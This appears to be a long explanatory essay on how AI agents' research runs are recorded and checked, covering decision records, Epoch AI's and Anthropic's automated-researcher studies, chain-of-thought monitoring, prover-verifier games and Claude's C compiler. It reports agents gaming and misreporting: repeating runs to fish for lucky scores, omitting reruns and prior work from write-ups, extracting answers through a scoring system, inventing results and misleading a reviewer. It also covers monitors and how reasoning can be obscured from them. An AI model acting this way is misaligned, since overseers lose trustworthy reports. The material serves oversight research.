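All but the last of these signs require a researcher in the conversation. Nobody is there to agree or comment during an overnight run, so many entries would have to wait until morning unless the agent settled them itself. The design suits people who work alongside an agent better than people who come back to a finished run.

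A second tool, the compiler, builds artifacts from existing papers, code and logs. It can't recover a failed experiment that appears in none of them.

### How the format is checked

Checking has three levels. At the first level, a program checks that the required files and fields exist and that every link leads somewhere. None of the 30 artifacts in the study passed on the first attempt, most often because of broken links, but all passed within three rounds of corrections.

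At the second level, an AI auditor judges whether the evidence supports the claims, without running any code. The team tested it by planting five errors in each of 23 artifacts:

| Planted error | Artifacts in which the auditor found it |
|---|---|
| A claim cites an experiment that doesn't exist | 23 of 23 |
| A claim recommends an approach listed as a dead end | 23 of 23 |
| A claim is much broader than its evidence | 23 of 23 |
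| A claim lacks a condition that would refute it | 21 of 23 |
| An experiment supports a claim that doesn't exist | 5 of 23 |

The auditor's list of errors was more useful than its grades. For 17 of the 23 artifacts, it rounded the average score up just enough to pass, although each contained five planted errors.

At the third level, an agent reruns small versions of the main experiments and checks whether the results point in the same direction.

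### Three experiments with AI readers

Liu and colleagues compared agents given the artifact with agents given what most readers get, a paper and usually its code. In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 450 questions about 30 projects, and a stronger Claude model graded the answers. Accuracy was 93.7% with the artifact and 72.4% without it.

The gap was widest on 35 questions about failed attempts, where agents with the artifact answered 81.4% correctly and agents without it answered 15.7%. The agents without it had almost no source for these answers, so the result confirms that a later agent can find failures if somebody records them, but it doesn't test the format. The questions that the published papers could answer are a fairer test. On those, agents with the artifact answered 96.7% correctly, against 89.8% for agents without it, and used 12% fewer tokens.

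In the second experiment, agents tried to reproduce results from 15 papers. They met 64.4% of the requirements with the artifact and 57.4% without it, weighted by task difficulty. However, the team had compiled the artifacts partly from PaperBench's lists of requirements, and the judge scored the agents against requirements from the same lists. Some of the improvement may come from the information the artifacts took from those lists.

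In the third experiment, agents had eight hours to beat the reference solution on each of five RE-Bench tasks. One agent had a polished write-up of that solution, and the other also had a record of what earlier agents had tried. The team removed every earlier attempt that had beaten the reference, so neither agent could copy a winning answer.

The agent with the record made useful progress sooner on all five tasks and finished ahead on three. One task was to build a program that gets an older language model to solve 165 coding problems. Within ten minutes, the agent with the record had learned from the record that a library of hand-written solutions was more promising than better prompts, and after four and a half hours it had solved 78 problems. The other agent worked on prompts for more than six hours before it had the same idea, which took it from 39 problems to 68. On another task, the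 agent without the record tried an approach after 19 minutes, gave up on it, and tried it again five and a half hours later.

On the other two tasks, the record seems to have held the agent back. In one, which was to speed up a calculation on a graphics processor, the agent without the record noticed that the inputs would fit into a quarter of the memory and redesigned the program around this. The agent with the record kept to the design recommended there. When the team repeated both tasks with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent with the record did better each time. A record may help most when it contains ideas that the model would not have found alone. With so few runs per task, chance could also explain some of these differences.

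Every reader in these experiments was an AI. An AI also graded the first two experiments, and automatic scoring programs graded the third. They therefore provide no direct evidence about whether the artifact helps people understand a run.

### Build-and-Find: recovering a design from the code

A separate record would matter less if the next agent could work out the design from the code. *BUILD-AND-FIND* (Lin, 2026) tested how well agents do this. A builder agent received a detailed specification and wrote either a small database or a small web framework. A finder agent then received only the finished code and 15 multiple-choice questions about its intended behaviour and design. One question was about how the framework arranges its middleware, the components that process a request before the main code handles it. The correct answer is that they run in the order the program registered them.

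Six models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, took both roles. They built 48 programs, 41 of which compiled, and each finder inspected each of the 41 three times.

The first stage measures whether finders answer correctly and consistently. They got 96.7% of the answers right, but agents that saw only the questions, without any code, got 97.2% right, so the high score is almost no evidence about the code. A later review of the programs found that 195 of the 592 cases Lin had counted as implementing the intended choice were unclear or wrong. Even in those 195 cases, finders had picked the intended answer 97.3% of the time.

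Lin also asked eight of the questions without answer choices. Two finders answered correctly in 38 of 48 attempts with the code and 13 of 48 without it. This is better evidence that agents can recover a design from code, though it covers only one database and one web framework.

The second stage compares effort, using only inspections in which the finder answered every scored question correctly. Lin counts how many new bytes the finder reads or sends in its searches, and divides this by the figure for the builder whose code took that finder the least effort. A builder's score is the geometric mean of these ratios:

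$$R = (r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_n)^{1/n}$$

For example, if the ratios are 1.5 and 1.2, the score is $\sqrt{1.8}$, or about 1.34. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5's programs scored 1.03 and Claude Opus 4.7's scored 1.51, so finders needed roughly 50% more effort for Claude's. MiMo 2.5 Pro scored 1.98, but only its databases compiled.

OpenAI's models tended to write compact programs with short documentation, while Claude's explained more in prose. A measure that counts bytes may favour short programs, and a person might prefer the longer explanation. Lin says the study doesn't measure how easily people could maintain the code.

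Even a correct answer about the middleware describes only what the code does. It may be impossible to tell from the code why anyone chose that design, as with the thermometer function that discards readings of 85.

### One decision in four kinds of record

In the example of the overnight run, the agent traced a training fault to the order of the data. Suppose it had also left this record, in which all the details are invented:

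```
decision: shuffle all documents before training
made_by: agent, not yet confirmed by a person
problem: loss stops falling after step 4,000
alternatives:
  - halve the learning rate: still stalls, final loss 3.05 (run 9)
  - mix the sources by hand: not tried, too slow for new data
reason: the files group documents by source, so the model sees
  only legal texts after step 4,000
evidence:
  - original order: final loss 3.10, 3.08, 3.12 (runs 1-3)
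  - shuffled: final loss 2.91, 2.93, 2.92 (runs 15-17)
code: data/loader.py, function shuffle_documents
revisit_if: someone wants to train on documents in a planned order
```

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. Shuffling reduced the average from 3.10 to 2.92. The difference of 0.18 is much larger than the variation between repeated runs, which is at most 0.04, so shuffling probably helped. The evidence for the stated reason is weaker, because none of these runs tested whether the legal texts caused the stall. A colleague who later wants to start with easy documents and move on to difficult ones will know from the last line that this choice needs another look. (Decision entries in Liu and colleagues' format have the choice, the alternatives and the evidence, but no such condition.)

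Most projects already keep other records. Programmers usually save code changes in Git, which tracks versions, with a short commit message for each set of changes. Agents often write a plan file before they start, and the execution log contains everything they did.

| Record | What it would probably preserve | What a later reader might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Commit message | "Shuffle documents before training", attached to the changed lines | The failed attempt with the learning rate, and the reason for shuffling |
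| Plan file | The intention to try a lower learning rate and then check the data order | What happened, unless the agent updated the plan |
| Raw log | Every command and result, including run 9 | The reason, if the agent never wrote it down, and an easy way to find any of this |
| Decision record | The choice, alternatives, reason, evidence and condition together | Anything the agent left out |

*Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) proposes adding structured lines to commit messages for constraints, rejected alternatives and instructions to later agents. This needs no new software to store the record, and it keeps the reasons attached to the code.

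But a commit contains only what was left when the agent saved its work. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examined a 21,000-line program written entirely by Claude, along with the session transcripts, to-do list and notes. The program's tests caught an error in 14.3% of the cases where Claude generated code. Claude corrected these errors before committing, so only the transcripts show them. Asking Claude for an explanation afterwards could not fully replace a record, since its explanations of existing mechanisms were accurate 91.1% of the time and its proposals for design fixes only 79.4%.

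Linking the log to the commit preserves both. *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (2026) describes an engineer who interrupts an agent on Monday to forbid retrying failed messages after a fixed delay, because the retries would overwhelm the receiving system as it recovers. The session is stored with a link to the commit. On Friday, somebody asks about the choice and gets an answer that cites the engineer's remark. Nobody had to write documentation, but the answer depended on the engineer having stated the reason during the session.

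A log often contains only part of the answer to a reviewer's question. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven things reviewers want to know about a change. The log directly records which agent, model and prompt produced the change, but reviewers have to infer most of the others from clues it contains. For instance, the log may show that a test passed after the last edit, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the test exercised the changed code.

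### Effort and upkeep

Researchers have long had little reason to document their failures, because it takes time and brings few rewards. Liu and colleagues argue that an agent can now do it in the background from material that already exists. They don't report how much of people's time this takes or saves. After about six weeks, the artifact they kept for their own paper had 38 session logs and 94 observations that had not yet been turned into formal entries, which suggests that some work remains.

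Adding more material can also make a record less useful. In one dead end recorded in that artifact, agents had trouble answering questions about failures. The team thought that cutting the code folder by about two thirds would help, but accuracy stayed at 57.5%. The lesson in the entry is that even about 200 lines in one folder can make agents miss the failures stored in another.

Records also go out of date. Another real entry, from 9 March, records the decision to divide the artifact into three parts and lists a four-part version among the alternatives, but the published format has four parts. As shown in the paper, the entry doesn't link to the decision that replaced it, so an agent that read only this entry would get the design wrong.

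Old advice can mislead a newer model in the same way. In one of the RE-Bench tasks where the agent did worse with the record, it spent its time on designs that earlier models had found promising. It scored 1.02, while the agent without the record scored 0.69 (lower is better). Liu and colleagues suggest labelling entries with the type of model they came from, and having agents repair outdated entries as they use them, but they haven't tested either idea. Recording the condition for revisiting a decision is a safeguard that takes less work, though somebody still has to notice when the condition applies.

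### Whether people can use these records

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that human experts may find such detailed records illegible, and that relying on them could hinder oversight. Liu and colleagues describe their artifact as "designed not to be read, but to be operated". Their rules remove hedges and connecting phrases, which help human readers judge how sure a writer is.

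They answer that an agent can turn the artifact into whatever form a person prefers, but then the person depends on that agent's summary. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) found that AI-written summaries of session logs in a scientific software project shortened or obscured what the agent had decided. It recommends giving the agent standing instructions to preserve the important decisions.

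It is also unclear how much people want these records. Developers in *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) disagreed about whether seeing the history of an AI conversation would affect how they review code. The 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) considered independent reasoning more important than tests or explanations before approving a code change written by AI, and they valued a clear statement of who was responsible for the change. The researchers Suh and colleagues interviewed might have more use for such records, since they struggled to reconstruct what their agents had decided.

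### Records written to look good

The checks can give an agent a reason to invent entries. At the first level, the `trace` folder must contain at least eight entries, including a decision and a dead end. An agent that has no dead end to report may make one up to pass, even though its instructions forbid this. The auditor at the second level might not notice, because it compares the artifact only with itself. The reruns at the third level are a stronger safeguard, but they can test only claims about results, not whether the agent considered an alternative or whether the reason it gave was its actual reason.

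Estes and colleagues propose using fixed rules to extract the record from the log, instead of having the agent write it. Every item would cite a step in the log, and a second program would confirm that the step exists and contains the quoted text. The record would label the agent's own reasoning as the agent's explanation and note whether the agent had written each test. This would prevent an agent from adding a failed experiment that it never ran.

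They have good reason to be cautious about agents' own descriptions. They cite a study of 23,247 code changes submitted by agents, in which the most common inconsistency was a description of work that the code didn't contain. They have not yet tested their method with human reviewers. When they do, their main measure will be how often reviewers approve incorrect changes, according to their plan.

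## Research reports that overstate what was found

Most people who return to a finished run start with the agent's report. Decision records and viewers such as Atlas help readers who suspect a problem, but a confident report may give them no reason to suspect one. In 2026, three research groups compared agents' results with the experiments behind them and found problems that require different checks.

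### Epoch AI's test of invention

The research group Epoch AI tested whether an agent could invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The group tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each model got 3,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs) and no internet access. It had to develop a new technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training on large amounts of text, and beat a strong existing baseline. The task included every step, from coming up with the idea to writing the code, running the experiments and deciding when to stop.

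Epoch scored each method by how much of SDPO's improvement over the baseline it achieved. If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60 (invented numbers), a method that scored 53.5 would have achieved 35% of the improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the parts of the method that were within the task's scope, the share fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

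### What the write-ups left out

Both models reported better results than this. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives chance more opportunities to produce a good score. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, and its results vary with a standard deviation of one point. The best of five runs will then score about 51.2 on average, and the best of ten about 51.5. On the invented scale above, someone who reported only the best of ten runs would appear to have achieved 15% of the human gain with a method that does nothing. (Epoch excluded gains from reruns before it arrived at Sol's 15%.)

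The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measurements, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking (getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task), but they can't tell whether the models meant to cheat, were confused or behaved incoherently.

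The write-ups also exaggerated how new and useful the methods were. They explained the mechanisms in detail, though these had little effect, and they barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the model's reasoning showed that it had started from that work. Owen and Bye note that these descriptions weren't directly untrue. A reader might therefore check every sentence, find nothing wrong, and still believe that the agent had invented something useful.

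Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and they left out similar things. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partially reimplementing SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account, though it had searched for "SDPO" in the code Epoch supplied. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several disappointing experiments, and presented as its main novelty a change that contributed little to its score. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves, which removes much of the benefit of handing research to an agent.

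### Two papers with honest data and poor conclusions

An agent can also report its data honestly and still draw the wrong conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, graded the result.

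One question was about the personas a language model can adopt and how precisely people can control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a table of data no longer resembles the data a prediction model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, GPU credits, and a computer with full web access.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired nearly every technical fault without help, and their literature reviews impressed the graders. Their early hypotheses resembled the graders' own first ideas, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then changed its goal and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

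Viet Nguyen gave the detector paper 1 out of 6. He called it "a huge leap" to go from a few failed signals to the claim that no signal inside the model could work. David Africa gave the persona paper 2 out of 6. He found the experiments bizarre and said the main personality traits appeared hand-picked and one measure might be circular. Both complained about the writing, which Africa found so "dense and heavily hedged" that he often couldn't tell what the agent had done.

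Kirgis and colleagues found no experiments that the agents had hidden or misrepresented. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and supplied code that reproduced the results in their papers. Subagents, which handle parts of the work for the main agent, invented or misreported results five times. The main agent had been told to double-check their results and caught all five cases.

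The agents also had repeated warnings that their papers were weak. A reviewing subagent that saw only the finished PDF never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It objected that six hand-designed statistics could not show that no advantage existed, which is essentially Nguyen's criticism. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started over. Their final reports cited the approval of the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of the outside AI tools they had consulted. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that this tool cannot be trusted on its own, and that reviewers who can also see the artifacts find three kinds of failure.

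Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The team acknowledges that some of its members were known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software and saw much the same failures. Some experts said in a Nature report, which appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), that a stricter set-up would have prevented some of these failures. The team did not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. That restriction may also have lowered Fable 5's score in Epoch's test.

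More recent models may well design experiments better. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). But *TasteVal* scores how well the resulting solution performs, so a high score does not show that a model would describe its findings fairly.

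### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Agents can do very well when a single number defines success, but then they also have a number to game. In April 2026 Anthropic reported on nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak teacher stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered:

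$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct answers} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct answers. If the student reaches 75% with only the weak teacher's help, it has recovered 0.75 of the 20-point gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They chose their own experiments, shared findings on a forum, and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked.

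Some agents used the scoring system to extract the correct answers. An agent can change a single yes-or-no answer and resubmit, and if the score goes up, the new answer is right. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. They also trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, states that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

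Even so, the agents had unlimited submissions and could tune their methods to the test questions, so tests on other data are better evidence than the score of 0.97. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made programming worse. When Anthropic tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement was half a point, which could easily be chance. Summaries written by people can also differ from the experiments. In its summary, Anthropic calls this method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78.

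Wen and colleagues could still understand what the agents had found, in far less time than they would have needed to invent the methods themselves. But they describe one idea as alien. The method rates each training example by how well the weak teacher's label fits the strong model's internal representation of similar examples, then discards the lower-rated half. They expect that agents trained only for results will eventually produce ideas that people can't easily verify, which would make science "merely hill-climbing". They suggest training agents to be legible, so that people can follow and check their work.

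*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a follow-up in August, tried a simpler safeguard. Agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper on its method, with the motivation, the data, the settings and at least five references. The system froze this text before the agent saw any results, so the agent couldn't adjust the motivation to suit them. Another AI model, acting as a monitor, compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way.

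This would have helped with some of what went wrong in Epoch's test. An agent that has to cite related work in advance will find it harder to present an old method as new, although it can still choose convenient references. But the short papers contain no results, so they can't prevent an agent from overstating its results later. Chen and colleagues handled that separately, with a benchmark the agents never saw. The top method for each of the ten problems improved on the untrained model there too.

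### Which evidence exposes which fault

A single confidently worded report can contain an experimental error, an overstated conclusion and an invented reason, and a check that exposes one may miss the others.

| Fault | Example | What can expose it | What it can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the experiment | A subagent reports a result that the program never produced | Rerunning the code and comparing the output with the report | A careful reading of the report alone |
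| Overstated conclusion | The agent presents its luckiest run as an improvement, or a few failed detectors as evidence that none can exist | Raw data from every run, and independent replication with new random seeds and new data | Rerunning the agent's own code, which may give the same numbers |
| Invented reason | The agent says that a pilot experiment led to its choice, but it never ran one | The execution log, or repeating the decision without the supposed cause | A successful replication of the result |

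The detector paper shows why rerunning the code isn't enough. Anyone could reproduce its results with the agent's script, and the conclusion would still go far beyond them. Testing other signals or realistic data would give better evidence. If a reported model was the luckiest of several runs, it will probably do well again when a colleague retests it on the same questions. To check the method, the colleague has to train new models with it and look at their average, or find the other runs in the raw data.

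Some errors are in the design of the experiment. Africa, for example, suspected that one of the persona measures was circular. In such cases the code does exactly what the agent intended, so only someone who questions the measure will notice the error. This is the most demanding check because it takes an expert.

### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

None of these studies proved that an agent had invented a reason, which is harder to establish because it requires knowing what caused the agent's choice. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects those causes. They usually test faithfulness by changing something that should affect the answer and checking whether the answer changes. In the climate experiment described earlier, for example, the final answer barely changed when the reasoning contained a false premise.

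Most recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text known as the chain of thought. In Epoch's test this text was more honest than the final report, since it contained the admission about fishing for better checkpoints. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern. Their monitor read the full records for 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model and hoped for a luckier score, and one agent wrote that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases an agent had built training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer. (Some did more than one of these.)

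A monitor that relies on the model's reasoning will miss cheating that the model doesn't write down, so the 2.4% figure may be too low. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

These admissions show that the chain of thought can contain information the report omits, but not that it is complete or that each step led to the next. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines models that reach correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems with invalid reasoning, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the written steps produced it. The paper cites one study that found models struggle to evade monitors when a task requires written reasoning, and another that found training on documents about monitoring leads models to obscure their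 reasoning.

Better models may also be harder to follow. Roytburg and Sridhar (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how much it helped them finish the task. Across 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, those from the highest-performing models were among the least helpful. A weak model isn't a person, but weak models could also check mathematical and logical work more easily when the reasoning scored well on this measure. The relationship was weaker for reasoning that depends mainly on facts.

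Some future systems may reason less in words. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites a September Fortune report that safety experts feared GPT-6 Astra's architecture would make models harder to control. If a model reasons in numbers that no one can read, the log will still record its actions but will lack the written reasoning, which was the most candid source in Epoch's test.

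### The prover–verifier game

Legibility is a more modest goal than faithfulness. A solution is legible if a reader can check whether it is correct, regardless of how the model found it. In 2024, a team at OpenAI tried to train models directly to produce legible solutions. One member, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, later worked on both of Anthropic's studies of automated researchers, which helps explain why legibility training appears in those studies as a remedy.

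Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used grade-school math problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely each one was to be correct. The prover's task was to convince the verifier, using correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong solutions in its sneaky role.

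Suppose a problem asks how many rolls a baker has left after making 60, selling a third of them in the morning and selling half of the rest in the afternoon. A helpful solution subtracts 20, halves the remaining 40 and gets 20. A sneaky one subtracts 20, then subtracts half of the original 60 and gets 10. The sneaky solution's arithmetic is correct, but it misinterprets "half of the rest", and a hurried reader could easily miss the mistake.

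Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The verifier learns from a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover practises both roles on other problems, and reinforcement learning rewards it according to the verifier's scores and the known answers.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the verifier's training material.
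4. Both models start again from their original state, and the verifier trains on the larger mixture.

In the version that worked best, the reward for a solution depends on *V*, the verifier's score minus the average score for that batch of solutions:

$$R = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role} \\ -V & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

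The helpful prover earns the most reward for correct solutions that the verifier readily accepts, and the sneaky prover for wrong ones. The sneaky prover keeps finding weaknesses in the verifier, which then trains on the solutions that exploit them in the next round. Over several rounds, sneaky provers needed more and more training to fool the verifier.

To test whether this helped people, the team gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover trained only to get correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. When the prover trained with the game instead, the contractors' speed and accuracy improved from round to round. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. Far more of the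 helpful solutions were correct. The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, although that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The game worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover in initial training. Training on the game became unstable when the verifier had used a ten-thousandth as much. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust, and the prover's solutions were hard for people to read.

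### The cost in accuracy and what followed

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained in the prover-verifier game to write legible solutions got about 60% of the problems right, while the one trained only for correct answers got about 80%. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy the legibility tax, and suggested that a model might avoid it by keeping its own reasoning separate from the proof it shows to others.

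Kim and Lee first trained a solver only to be correct. A second model, the translator, then rewrote each solution so that a small verifier could check it, without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and accuracy after translation was 56.9%. In their own reconstruction of the original prover-verifier game, accuracy was only 22.3%. They acknowledge that part of this much larger loss may have occurred because their prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. The models were also small and old, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

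Translating a solver's text changes what readers can learn from it. Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it gives the same answer as the solver, and 99.8% of translations did. But the translator may justify that answer with an argument the solver never used. This hardly matters for a mathematics problem, because a valid argument is a good reason to believe the answer no matter who thought of it. Someone who wants to know why an agent dropped a hypothesis, however, needs the agent's original reason, and a well-written substitute would mislead them.

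Other work tries to make the reasoning itself easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) adds a post-training objective that rewards reasoning a monitor can use, and Chen and colleagues propose having automated researchers practise on monitorability benchmarks.

None of this has been tried on research reports like those in Epoch's test. The prover–verifier game would be hard to apply to them because it needs known answers to decide which solutions to reward, and open research questions don't have any. Kirgis and colleagues considered whether AI reviewers could serve as the judge, since the reviewers found many of the same faults as the human graders. But both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether those reviewers would have recognised a good one. Clear writing also doesn't solve the problem of omissions. A report that leaves out nine failed reruns may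 be easier to follow than one that lists them, and a verifier could detect the omission only if it also received the execution log.

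## A large program written by agents: Claude's C compiler

People can test a program by running it, which they can't do with a research report. But to change a large program, they also have to know how it works inside. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which describes a compiler of about 100,000 lines that agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in two weeks. Anthropic published the code, and experienced compiler engineers soon reported what they could understand of it.

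### What a compiler does

A compiler translates a program from a language that people write, here C, into instructions that a processor can carry out. It works in stages. Take this small function, which multiplies a number by five in a roundabout way:

```
int scale(int w) { return w * (2 + 3); }
```

The compiler splits the text into words and symbols, then arranges them in a tree, which shows that the addition comes before the multiplication. From the tree it produces an intermediate representation, a simpler language that doesn't depend on the type of processor:

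```
a = 2 + 3
b = w * a
return b
```

Many compilers give each name in this language exactly one value, a convention called static single assignment, which makes the code easier to analyse. Because `a` can only be 5, the optimizer can shorten the first two lines to `b = w * 5`. A code generator then chooses instructions for a particular processor and writes them as assembly, a readable form of machine code. An assembler turns the assembly into binary code, and a linker joins the pieces into a file that people can run. A mistake at any stage can silently produce a wrong program, and programmers will usually look for the fault in their own code first.

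### Sixteen agents without a manager

Carlini asked for a compiler written from scratch in Rust, compatible with the established compiler GCC and able to compile the Linux kernel. He specified a few features, such as static single assignment, but did not say how to build them. Sixteen agents worked in parallel without internet access. Whenever an agent's session ended, a short script started a new one with the same prompt and no memory of the last.

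No agent was in charge. Most took the next obvious problem, but a few had standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code, criticising the design or maintaining the documentation. An agent claimed a task by saving a text file with a name such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, and Git stopped a second agent from claiming the same task.

This worked well while there were hundreds of failing tests to divide among the agents. When they reached the Linux kernel, however, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was somewhere in that selection, and the agent could narrow it down. This let each agent work on different files.

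The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000, or about 20 cents per line of code. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, as well as large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites Carlini tried.

The compiler fell short in other respects. Its assembler and linker were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. The programs it compiled were less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimizations off. It also couldn't make the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors small enough. Its version took up more than 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32, so it called GCC for that step.

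### Notes for the next agent

To help each new session get started, Carlini told the agents to keep extensive READMEs (text files that introduce a folder of code) and progress files, and to update them often. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches. Carlini also designed the test output for agents. The tests printed a few lines at most and put each error on the same line as its reason, so that a text search would find both. He had to keep reminding himself that he was writing the tests for Claude and not for himself.

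Human readers now have these notes to work from. Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, the project's front page, lists a design document, a README for each part of the source code, the tests and a folder of ideas for future work. By late April the commit history contained 3,982 commits. The READMEs alone come to about 18,000 lines. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 50 hours to read them and more than seven working weeks to read the code.

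A person wrote only one paragraph of all this, warning that nobody has validated the code, that the documentation may contain false claims, and that people shouldn't use the compiler. Elsewhere the page describes the compiler as a drop-in replacement for GCC. Carlini had said in February that it wasn't one yet. The agents had improved it by April, but the same page states that it silently ignores many options it doesn't recognise. A user who asks for a protection the compiler lacks may therefore get a program built without it, and no warning.

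Much of the record is also missing. The agents produced 140 million tokens, about 1,400 for each line of the compiler. A line of code takes perhaps ten tokens, so more than 99% of what they wrote, including their reasoning, is not in the finished program. Carlini's script saved session logs, but the published project layout doesn't include them. The agents recorded the tasks they claimed in the commit history, so it shows which task led to which change, but not necessarily why the agent chose that solution.

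### What compiler engineers recognised

In *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner (2026), who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, could explain much of the design without any logs. He found that the first major commit had set up the basic architecture, which followed the classic structure that universities teach. Several of the names are familiar from LLVM, such as Mem2Reg, a step that turns variables stored in memory into values that are each assigned only once. An engineer who knows LLVM understands from this name what the step is for and why many later optimizations depend on it.

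Lattner already had most of what Naur would call the program's theory when he came to the code, as number theorists did with the quasi-Riemann proof. He thinks that Claude effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust, so the documentation of those compilers, and the people who know them, can help to explain this one. He saw nothing novel in the code. shbhmrzd (2026) reports that critics made a similar point in February, calling a C compiler a "solved problem" with endless training data. This lack of novelty makes the project less impressive as an invention but much easier to understand afterwards.

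Derek Jones, who has written several commercial compilers, also found his way around the 351 files quickly. In *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, Jones (2026) judged the code surprisingly well organised after a few hours with it. He suspected that Claude had copied it from existing compilers, but he searched for a selection of its comments and found no matches.

Jones's experience helped him understand much of what the code did, but it misled him about who had made the decisions. He thought the READMEs looked like edited prompts, and guessed that a human team had given the model a detailed specification of how the stages should connect. But Carlini says that he gave little detail about the design and that the agents wrote the READMEs for one another.

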